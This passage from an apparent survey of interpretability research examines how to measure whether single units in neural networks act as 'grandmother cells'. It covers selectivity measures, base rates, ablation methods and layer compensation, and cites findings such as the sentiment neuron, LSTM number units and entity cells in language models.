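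Many learned features may be individual neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but approximate an MLP block's output from its input. They looked for features whose input and output directions both closely matched those of one neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for more than half of feature activity in most models. Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share rose from 57.9% in the smallest to 82.8% in the largest.

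The remaining features were less reliable. When the researchers trained a million-feature transcoder twice, from different random starting weights, only about 22,000 features appeared both times, and nearly half of those matched a neuron. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of features that matched known addition neurons cut accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had a strong effect.

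These results make the natural-basis reply convincing only for late layers, since neuron-like features were much rarer in early ones. Even in late layers, neurons tended to have a single clear meaning only at their strongest activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best learned feature responded most strongly to text containing the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. For the colour red, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined small groups of neurons into a cleaner "red" feature. The researchers are unsure whether the model itself uses such combinations as features.

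Designers can also influence how well units line up with concepts. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that allows only a few neurons to be active at once. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote a description of each of 100 neurons, then used it to predict which new examples would activate that neuron. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, it was right about 61% of the time.

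## How selective a unit must be to count as a grandmother cell

Part of the dispute over grandmother cells is about measurement, because a unit can be almost perfectly selective by one measure and fail another. Gale and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Most of the units they analysed in one layer scored very high on the class selectivity index, but none passed the localist test.

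### Five alternatives to the index

The index compares a unit's average activation for its best class with its average for the rest. Gale and colleagues also used these measures:

- Localist selectivity: a unit passes if every image of one class activates it more than any other image does. This is the jitterplot test from the recurrent networks.
- Precision over the top 60: the share of the 60 most activating images that belong to one class.
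- Recall at perfect precision: the share of a class that activates the unit more than any image from outside the class. A localist unit scores 1.
- Informedness: choose a threshold, add the share of the class above it (recall) to the share of all other images below it (specificity), and subtract 1. Guessing scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1.
- Human naming of synthesised images: a program adjusts an artificial image until it activates the unit as strongly as possible, and people name the object they see in it.

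In fc7, the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed had an index above 0.9. For each of these units, the average activation for the best class was more than 19 times the average for the other classes. Yet no unit was localist. The best recall at perfect precision was 0.08, which means that at least one image from another class activated that unit more strongly than 92% of the images in the right class did.

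A unit that is silent most of the time can have a high index. Suppose a network has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each, and one unit's activation is always either 0 or 10. It responds to 50 of the 1,000 school buses and to two images in every other class. Its average activation is 0.5 for school buses and 0.02 for the other classes, so its index is 0.48 / 0.52, or about 0.92. But it doesn't respond to 950 of the buses, and it responds to 1,998 images of other things. A unit that responded to only one image in the whole set would have the maximum index of 1.

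### The monarch butterfly unit

Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a monarch butterfly detector if we consider only the 60 images that activate it most. Of these, 59 show monarchs, a precision of 0.98. But the set contains 1,241 monarch images, so 95% of them fall below the top-60 threshold, and 72 don't activate the unit at all.

The top 60 are about one in 12,000 of the 721,536 images in the set. The cutoff of 60 comes from Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), who showed people the 60 image regions that most activated each unit in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. The raters named a common theme and marked the images that didn't fit it. About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. This test was easier than Gale and colleagues', because raters could choose any theme, including "blue" or "vertical lines", while Gale and colleagues counted only ImageNet classes.

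A unit's strongest responses can make it look more selective than it is. Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons in the language model Pythia-6.9B that both activate on JavaScript. They used each neuron to rank functions from a collection of code in several languages, then kept the highest-ranked functions until they had as much text as all the JavaScript in the collection. One neuron's selection had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98 out of 1. The other's scored 0.09, only slightly better than the 0.06 for a random selection. The second neuron seems to respond to web code more generally.

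Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether neurons respond to all and only the text that fits their descriptions. They sampled 300 descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. Each description had scored at least 0.8 in an earlier evaluation. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the test cases that fit their descriptions, and only half of the cases that activated them fit the descriptions. The earlier evaluation had used ten excerpts per neuron, five that strongly activated it and five chosen at random. Random excerpts rarely include near misses, such as "2001" for a neuron that responds only to "2000".

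### Rare classes produce many false alarms

Gale and colleagues also objected that the most selective units in AlexNet missed many images of their class, had many false alarms, or both. The objection about missed images is sound, but false alarms need more careful interpretation because each class makes up so few of the images.

Monarchs make up 1,241 of the 721,536 images, or about one in 581. Imagine a unit that responds to every monarch and to only 5% of everything else. That is good tuning, with an informedness of 0.95. But 5% of the other 720,295 images is about 36,000 false alarms, so only 3% of the images that activate the unit show monarchs. With the same tuning, that share depends entirely on how common monarchs are:

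| Monarchs in the image set | Share of the unit's responses that are to monarchs |
|---|---|
| One in 2 | 95% |
| One in 10 | 69% |
| One in 100 | 17% |
| One in 581 | 3% |

A high share of false alarms therefore comes from the rarity of the class as well as poor tuning. This unit's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.17% for half of its responses to be correct.

Such a unit could still be very useful to the network. Its response makes the odds of a monarch 20 times higher, raising the probability from 0.17% to 3%. If three units had this tuning and made their mistakes independently, a response from all three would raise the probability to 93%. The next layer could therefore recognise monarchs well by combining the units, even though none of them would be a reliable monarch detector alone.

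Plain accuracy has the opposite problem, because it makes detectors of rare things look good. Labelling every image "not a monarch" would be 99.8% accurate, which beats the imaginary unit's 95%. The face unit trained on YouTube frames is easier to judge because faces made up 35% of its test set, so always answering "not a face" would be about 65% accurate. The unit's accuracy was about 82%. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) also reports 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters sampled from the training data. The trained unit therefore beat the best filter by about eight points, a smaller gain than its 17 points or so over always answering "not a face".

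The airplane unit in the scene network of Bau and colleagues shows both effects. Its 85.6% accuracy gives equal weight to airplanes and other objects, so its informedness is 2 × 0.856 − 1, or about 0.71. Airplanes make up only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If the unit is equally accurate on airplanes and on everything else, and the classes are equally common, it would respond to about 84 other images for every airplane it responds to. Much of that is due to the rarity of airplanes, but a false-positive rate of 14% also reflects mediocre tuning.

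The size of the image set matters for the localist test too, because a single image can make a unit fail. Suppose each image from outside the class has a one in 100,000 chance of activating a unit more than the class member that activates it least. In the recurrent networks with 300 words, a letter unit had to separate its 30 words from 270 others, and a unit with the same error rate would pass 99.7% of the time. With 720,295 images from outside the class, about seven would activate the unit too strongly, and it would almost certainly fail. Recall at perfect precision has the same weakness, since one odd or mislabelled photograph can lower it drastically.

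Comparing the strict scores therefore exaggerates how much less selective AlexNet's units are than the letter units. But a grandmother cell should respond to every instance of its category, so the butterfly unit's failure to respond to 72 monarchs counts against it regardless of rarity or the size of the set.

### Testing the measures

A good measure should give a unit a lower score when its label is too narrow or too broad. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 measures for this. To make a label too narrow, they removed it from a random half of the inputs that had it. To make it too broad, they added it to random inputs until twice as many had it. They also tested how well each measure ranked correct labels above incorrect ones for units whose role was known, such as output units. The table shows some of the results, with the names adapted to the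 terms used here.

| Measure | Units whose score fell with the narrow label | Units whose score fell with the broad label | Ranking of correct labels (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the most activating inputs that fit the label | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Difference between average activations | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Informedness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 64% | 99.5% | 0.81 |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
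| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

Precision over the top 60 images belongs in the first row because labels that are too broad can score just as well as the right one. If all of a unit's top images show monarchs, they also all show insects and animals. The class selectivity index was not among the 18 measures. The closest measure was the difference between averages, which did poorly at detecting labels that were too narrow.

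Informedness avoids the base-rate problem, but it also works poorly for narrow labels. If a unit responds to all 1,241 monarchs and nothing else, removing half of the monarch labels turns about 620 of its responses into false alarms. These are less than 0.1% of the images without the label, so the unit's informedness drops only from 1 to 0.999, while its F1 drops to 0.67. A unit that responded equally to monarchs and one other species would still have an informedness of about 0.998 for monarchs. Informedness is therefore a poor test of whether a unit responds to *only* one rare thing. This may not matter much in practice, since informedness ranked correct labels about as well as F1 did.

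Network dissection's score, IoU, passed both checks, as did F1 and correlation, while average precision was borderline. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses average precision to choose neurons in language models. It ranks all sentences by a neuron's activation, calculates the precision at the position of each sentence that has the concept, and averages the results. If three sentences have the concept and rank first, second and tenth, the score is (1 + 1 + 0.3) / 3, or about 0.77. Unlike precision over the top 60, this measure counts every sentence that has the concept. But the study then selects the top-ranked neurons for each concept, so it would select some even if all the scores were weak.

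The choice of measure also changes how many selective units a study finds. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, looked for face selectivity in a version of VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. When they examined single positions within feature maps, an index like the one used by Morcos and colleagues classed up to 20% as face-selective. Three statistical measures classed at most 3% that way. When they examined whole feature maps, one of those three, d′, found the most, at up to 35%. (It divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the responses.)

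They also ranked feature maps by how much lesioning them harmed face recognition. None of the measures matched this ranking well. The index came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.29, so it carries a little information about a unit's importance.

### A search in hospital records

Knauer and Rodner searched for grandmother cells in TabPFN. They had the model use records from an emergency department to predict four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care, and examined 2,304 units, 192 in each of 12 layers.

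Their measures start from mutual information, here how much a unit's activation reveals about a given diagnosis. For each diagnosis, they found the share of units that were at least as informative as the unit in question. Then

surprisal = −log(share of units at least as informative)

selectivity = surprisal for one diagnosis / sum of surprisals for all diagnoses

The most informative unit for a diagnosis has a surprisal of −log(1 / 2,304), or 7.74, and a unit in the middle of the ranking has 0.69. For each outcome, the researchers picked the unit and diagnosis with the best combination of the two measures:

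| Outcome to predict | Diagnosis | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Admission to hospital | Transport accidents | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only the first two results were statistically significant.

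Knauer and Rodner call this selectivity "moderate", but even that may overstate it, because both measures depend on rankings. Some unit has to rank first for each diagnosis, even if no unit reveals much about it. The unit with a selectivity of 0.73 had a surprisal of 6.13 for congenital malformations, which leaves a total of about 2.3 for all other categories, or roughly 0.1 each. A surprisal of 0.1 means that about 90% of units were at least as informative. This unit was therefore less informative than most others about the other diagnoses, but it may still have responded to them.

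The follow-up study, *ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026), avoided this problem. It used the mutual information itself instead of rankings, excluded diagnoses with fewer than 100 cases, and tested for significance by shuffling the patients' diagnoses many times. Fewer than 1% of units were significantly tied to a particular diagnosis. The best matches were now for conditions such as depression, heart failure and cancer, and no longer included congenital malformations and transport accidents. Excluding rare diagnoses can't fully explain this change, because all 24 of the broadest categories, including those two, remained in the study. The new measures may be responsible, but the researchers had also switched to a newer version of TabPFN with twice as many layers.

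A unit can be shown to be selective only relative to the alternatives tested, so scores in both studies also depend on which diagnoses are on the list. Selectivity is one diagnosis's share of a total, so a shorter list tends to raise it. In the follow-up, this produced two clusters of significant results, with higher selectivity for the 24 broad categories than for the hundreds of narrower ones.

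### Matching the measure to the question

These measures conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions:

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| What activates the unit most strongly? | Precision over the top 60, or human naming of synthesised images |
| Does the unit separate a class from everything else without error? | Localist selectivity, or recall at perfect precision to see how close it comes |
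| How well does it separate them, regardless of how rare the class is? | Informedness |
| If the unit is active, how likely is the class to be present? | Precision at a stated threshold, with the class as rare as it normally is |
| Is the label too broad or too narrow? | F1, IoU or correlation |
| Does the network need the unit? | None of these; this takes a lesion |

The table omits the class selectivity index because the index measures only how far apart two averages are. A nearly perfect detector could have an index of 0.95, but so could a unit that responds to a few odd images in the class and not to the rest. Researchers can use the index to help choose which units to examine, but not to identify a grandmother cell.

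The other measures have no agreed cut-off either. Requiring perfect separation is faithful to the definition, but with hundreds of thousands of photographs, one wrong label could disqualify an otherwise perfect unit. A more practical standard would require a unit to respond to nearly all of its class and almost nothing else, with both rates reported at the same threshold. The JavaScript neuron comes close to meeting this standard, but the butterfly unit misses 95% of monarchs at its top-60 threshold.

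## What removing a unit can and cannot prove

Removing a unit tests whether a network needs it, but the damage also depends on whether other units do the same job, what value replaces the missing activation, and how later layers respond.

### Spare copies and idle units

Removing one of two duplicate units has no effect, as in the toy network with two units per class. Cumulative ablation avoids this problem by removing units one after another until no copies remain. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) used it to check the finding by Morcos and colleagues that selective units matter no more than others. They trained plain networks with two or four hidden layers on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, then ranked the units by mutual information with the classes and by selectivity for one class.

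When all the units of a digit-classifying network were ranked together, neither a unit's selectivity nor its information about the classes was a good guide to how much damage removing it would do. Removing the units with the least information even did more damage than removing random ones. But when the units were ranked within each layer, removing the most informative or selective ones generally did more damage than random removal.

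Comparing units across layers can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.2 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 10 and 12 points, respectively. Two units in a later layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit lowers accuracy more, but across both layers, the two least selective units have the largest effects. Real networks can resemble this example because units in later layers tend to be more selective and to have more spare copies.

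The paradox explains only part of the disagreement, because Morcos and colleagues found no sign that selective units mattered more even within single layers of their convolutional networks. Those networks used batch normalization. Amjad and colleagues also found no clear relationship between selectivity and damage in their own networks when they used batch normalization or sigmoid units. Selectivity therefore predicts damage within the layers of some networks but not others.

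Cumulative ablation can also show how much redundancy a layer has. In the fourth hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 units to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy.

Single lesions do more damage in a network with few units to spare. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It was 94.6% accurate, and removing single units from the first layer had very different effects:

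| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points; 6 and 8 lost about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | Several got worse, but 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 points | Mostly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | Little effect on any digit |

Unit 19 looks like a detector for the digit 1, but unit 12 matters far more to the network as a whole. Unit 6 and three others hardly matter, and their incoming weights barely changed during training. Removing a unit can therefore have no effect because the unit never acquired a role, even if no other unit duplicates it.

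Removing two units together often did more damage than the combined damage from removing each one separately. For example, more than half of the 6s became unrecognisable only when units 12 and 19 were both missing. Meyes and colleagues interpret such results as redundancy, but the units need not be copies of each other, as the six-unit toy code showed.

Meyes and colleagues also tested whether a damaged network could recover. They removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most important layers of VGG-19, an ImageNet classifier, and retrained the rest. After one epoch, the network's top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among its five best guesses) was within a point of its original level. Even after they had gradually removed about 80% of the filters in one of these layers, retraining brought accuracy back to within four points. A lesion shows what a trained network currently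 relies on, which may be more than the task requires.

### Zero, average or borrowed values

Morcos and colleagues set ablated units to zero because fixing each position in a feature map at its average over the training images did significantly more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks. A possible reason is that many units are inactive most of the time. The unit in the earlier example had activations of 0, 0, 0 and 4, so zero matches its activation for three of the four images, while the average of 1 matches none.

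Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this result in general. Setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their averages in ReLU networks trained with dropout, but using the averages sometimes did less damage in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. In language models, zeroing usually does more damage. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a reduced model needed more of its original components to perform well if the rest were set to zero instead of their averages. Zeros can distort the shared internal state that later components read.

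Resample ablation replaces an activation with one from a different input. The value is realistic, but the result depends on which input supplies it, so researchers need to average over several inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing the activation with the constant that harms performance least. If even that constant harms performance, the network was using the information in the activation.

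Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these methods on one scale. They paired true statements with false ones that differed in a single fact, and asked language models to judge each statement. For a given neuron, a dose of +1 is its normal activation on a statement, −1 is its activation on the opposite statement, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about which of the two is present. Replacing the activation with a value v gives a dose of

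λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint and Δ is the activation on the opposite statement minus the activation on the original. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner:

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5, the average over a wider set of statements | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | +2 |
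| The same activation with its sign reversed | −5 | +3 |

Only setting the neuron to the midpoint between its values for a true statement and its false partner removes the information. Setting it to zero moves its value for the true statement past its value for the false one, and doubles the normal signal on the false statement. If the model then failed only on true statements, a researcher might conclude that the neuron coded for "true", when the lesion had pushed every verdict towards "false".

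### When later layers compensate

Even with a sensible replacement value, later layers can compensate for the damage and hide it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model with 7 billion parameters factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a certain baseball player played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than before, which partly made up for the change. The model had not learned to do this from dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training, because it was trained without it.

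Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this self-repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and it sometimes more than made up for the loss.

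Part of the repair is a side effect of normalization, which divides the model's internal state by its size before the output. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division scales up everything that remains. If the correct word's score is 10, a 2% boost adds 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalization restored around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average in many layers, but they consider the figure only a rough guide.

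Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the pair adds 0.3. Removing the head also removes the input that caused the neuron to subtract, so the score falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most for the loss of one head often restored at least 10% of that head's contribution.

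Ahmad and colleagues argue that this opposition, present before any lesion, is the main explanation for self-repair. In each of four models, one or two neurons carried 53% to 57% of the true-or-false verdict. The researchers varied the dose of these core neurons and measured how much other units contributed to the correct verdict. Each contribution approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

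Suppose a unit has an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1. At the normal dose of +1, it contributes −0.5, which counts against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0, it contributes +0.5, which supports the correct verdict. The unit follows the same rule at both doses, although the change looks like compensation.

Of 81 units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights like this one. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two others fairly well. This is good evidence against the idea that these units switch on only after damage. However, the study covered a single task, and the researchers chose units whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere.

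A single lesion cannot distinguish a counterweight from a true backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* finds backups by measuring a component's importance before and after the main one is removed, but a counterweight's contribution also changes then. Partially ablating the main component is more informative, because a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal is weak enough, while a counterweight's contribution changes steadily.

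Compensation also occurs in image models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared removing a block from one such model with applying random disturbances of the same size. The compensation depended on what the block had computed, not only on the size of the disturbance.

### Lesions that destroy everything

A devastating lesion can also reveal very little about concepts. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the units that 21 language models could least afford to lose. They added noise to the input, ranked the units by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero one at a time. They stopped once the model's perplexity had risen at least tenfold. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and lower is better.)

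This took between 3 and 45 units, depending on the model. Removing three from Qwen2.5-72B, which has 72 billion parameters, raised its perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. Removing three from Gemma-7B raised its perplexity from about 10 to 6 × 10^21. In three models with 70 billion parameters or more, scores on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions, fell to zero. With seven units removed, Llama-3.3-70B answered simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, with a string of backslashes.

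These units are as necessary as any unit could be, but they don't represent France, arithmetic or any other single concept a researcher might test for. A researcher who tested only questions about France might wrongly conclude that they represent France. The search found the same units whatever text was used, in five languages, which suggests that they have a general role in running the model. Most were outputs of the final step of an MLP block, which compresses the block's results before they are added to the model's internal state. Removing even 1,000 units from earlier steps in the blocks did far less damage.

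### Sharing the blame between units

Qin and colleagues also removed every combination of the four critical units in Llama-3.2-1B:

| Units removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | About 1.6 million |

Single lesions suggest that none of these units matters. If you remove them in sequence, the last one seems to do all the damage, whichever it is. The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou used to rank filters in an image classifier, avoids both mistakes by averaging a unit's effect over every possible set of other units already removed. For unit i out of n units, it is

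φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of units other than i, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the damage from removing that set. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the units in S come before unit i in a random order. With four units, this probability is 1/4 when S is empty or contains all three other units, and 1/12 for each of the six sets in between. The second bracket is the extra damage from removing unit i as well as S.

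Going from three missing units to four raises perplexity far more than the earlier removals do, so each unit is credited with almost exactly a quarter of the total rise, or about 396,000. Removing any one of them alone raises perplexity by no more than 0.6.

A Shapley value is an average, and different arrangements can produce the same value. If any one of four units can do a job alone, each gets a quarter of the credit. Each also gets a quarter if the units independently do a quarter of the job each. Removing one unit would have no effect in the first case but a clear effect in the second.

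Calculating the values separately for each class helps distinguish shared units from dedicated ones. In the six-unit toy code, removing any two of class A's three units eliminates the class, so each of the three gets a third of the credit for A, as would each of three copies of an A unit in a localist code. But unit 1 in the toy code also gets a third of the credit for B, which a dedicated A unit would not.

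Units can also be informative only in combination. Amjad and colleagues describe two on-off units that indicate one class when exactly one of them is on and the other class when both or neither are. Each unit alone carries no information about the class, so its selectivity is zero, but fixing either one at zero reduces the network's accuracy to chance.

The main drawback of the Shapley value is the amount of computation it requires, because even 20 units have more than a million combinations. Ghorbani and Zou therefore had to estimate it from a sample of random orders.

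### Testing a claimed grandmother cell

Suppose a researcher suspects that one hidden unit in an image classifier is its school bus cell. If so, removing the unit should greatly reduce accuracy on school buses and leave the other classes almost unchanged, so the researcher has to report results for every class. Repeating the test with different replacement values for the unit's activation is also worthwhile, because the value itself may cause the damage.

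The next step is to remove other units from the same layer that are about as active. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 groups by how selective they were for a class and how active they were overall. Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage to that class, while removing many other selective groups had little effect. If the suspected bus cell is unusually active, removing it could therefore do more damage than removing quieter units simply because of its activity. Twenty matched units would be a bare minimum, since removing an ordinary unit would do more damage than removing any one of the twenty about one time in 21 by chance.

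*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied controls like these to groups of neurons. The researchers asked audio language models to judge from a recording whether a speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired, then selected neurons that were active more often for one group of speakers. They tested 24 sets, each containing 0.5% of a model's MLP neurons, against random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Only seven had a significantly larger effect. One of the strongest sets, in the model Kimi-Audio, changed 88% of correct "healthy" judgements to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets. The researchers also compared the eight strongest sets with equally active neurons, and six passed.

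The four sets of neurons with the largest effects did not change the models' judgements of speakers' gender, so their influence was fairly specific. But a simple classifier could predict the diagnosis about as well from random neurons as from the selected ones. The selected neurons had unusual control over the answer, even though information about the diagnosis was widely distributed. Similarly, evidence that a network relies on a bus cell would not show that other units lack information about buses.

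If removing the suspected bus cell has little effect, the researcher should look for copies. Good candidates are units that respond to the same images, or whose removal does much more damage once the first unit is gone. Removing the cell and its copies together should eliminate recognition of school buses and nothing else. The researcher should then try removing the same cell with different units, because a unit shared between classes can look dedicated to one class in a single combination. In the toy code, removing unit 1 with unit 2 eliminates recognition of class A, but removing it with unit 4 eliminates recognition of class B.

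An activation test can also expose a shared unit. The researcher gives the network pictures without a bus and raises the unit's activation to levels it normally reaches when a bus is present. A true bus cell should make only "school bus" more likely. Unit 2 in the toy code would fail this test, because activating it alone favours A and C equally.

Finally, the researcher should choose the unit and its class with one set of images and measure the damage with another. Suppose a lesion gives every image, whatever its class, a 4% chance of becoming unrecognisable. With 1,000 classes and 50 test images in each, the average class loses two images, but the worst-affected class will probably lose seven or eight, a drop in accuracy of 14 to 16 percentage points. If that class were school buses, the unit would look like a bus cell, but on new images the expected loss for buses would be only 4 points,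 the same as for every other class.

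## Single neurons in language models

The first famous neuron in a language model tracks whether a review is positive or negative. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found this "sentiment neuron" in a recurrent network with 4,096 units. They had trained the network to predict the next byte (roughly one character) in 82 million Amazon reviews, without labels showing which reviews were positive.

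A threshold on this unit alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and his co-authors concluded that the network stored almost all of its information about sentiment in this unit. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed the unit at 1 and negative reviews when they fixed it at −1, though some of the negative reviews still contained a positive sentence.

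Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained new classifiers on the same network's activations, with and without the sentiment neuron:

| Reviews | All units | All except the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (sentences) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (sentences) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
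| Product reviews | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered performance by at most 0.66 points, and on the Treebank, 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than that neuron alone. The network therefore had plenty of information about sentiment in other units.

This experiment withheld the sentiment neuron only from the new classifier and left it running in the network, so it was not a lesion in the usual sense. Because the network is recurrent, the other units may have got some of their information from the sentiment neuron at earlier steps. The experiment refutes the claim that one unit held nearly all the information, but it doesn't show how silencing that unit would affect the text the network generates.

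Research on sentiment has since moved from studying single units to studying directions in a model's activations. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a range of newer models represent sentiment mostly along a single direction.

### Two units for singular and plural

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, silenced units in a running model. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and had learned to predict words in Wikipedia text. They tested whether it preferred the right verb form, a test on which guessing would score 50%, in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where the verb must agree with "boys", not "car".

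They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two units stood out, number 776 and number 988:

| Start of sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |
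| The boys near Pat | 68.9% | 39.9% | Little change |
| The boys | 100% | Little change | Little change |

("Little change" means a drop of less than 10%.) Removing unit 776 damages agreement with plural subjects but has little effect on agreement with singular ones, and removing unit 988 does the opposite. This is a double dissociation, whereas a lesion that made the model worse at grammar in general would have damaged both kinds of agreement.

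The units work by holding on to a value. At each word, an LSTM unit updates its memory C using

new C = f × old C + i × candidate

where f (the forget gate) and i (the input gate) are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh each time, and the candidate is the new information on offer. With f near 1 and i near 0, the unit keeps what it has. Lakretz and his co-authors found a third unit, number 1150, that stays active from the subject to the verb and has unusually strong connections to the gates of both number units. Those connections push f up and i down, so "car" cannot overwrite "boys".

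The model also encodes number less locally, in ten other units that Lakretz and colleagues found to track the number of the most recent noun, whether or not it is the subject. On easy sentences, where no other noun comes between subject and verb, removing all ten impaired the model more than removing random sets of ten did. Accuracy on "the boys near Pat" probably fell below chance without unit 776, the plural unit, because these ten units would then push the model towards the singular verb, which agrees with "Pat".

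Ablating the two number units identified by Lakretz and his co-authors provides some of the best lesion evidence for localist units in any network. They call these units "grandmother" cells, but this uses the term loosely, since one unit handles all singular subjects and the other all plural subjects. Grammatical number in English also has only two values, so a model can dedicate units to it without using much of its capacity.

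In transformers, agreement seems to involve many more units. Arora and colleagues found a circuit for it in Llama 3.1 8B with on the order of 100 neurons. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) found that transformers reuse units across different kinds of agreement.

### Looking for a neuron for Barack Obama

A language model that can answer questions about thousands of people and places allows a much closer test of the grandmother cell idea. Earlier researchers had looked for neurons that store single facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) traces the term "knowledge neuron" to a 2022 study by Dai and colleagues, who treated a fact as a source, a relation and a target, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa. Yona and colleagues instead looked for neurons tied to the source, whichever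 fact about it was being asked about, and called them "entity cells".

They chose 200 well-known entities from PopQA, a set of questions and answers: 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other things, mostly titles of films and shows. They gave each model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

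Neurons differ in how active they normally are, so the researchers first standardised each activation. They subtracted the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation over the same prompts, giving a value z. The stability score is then

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where the mean and standard deviation are taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with z values of 8 and 10 has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 2 and 16 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 7, and scores about 12. The highest-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

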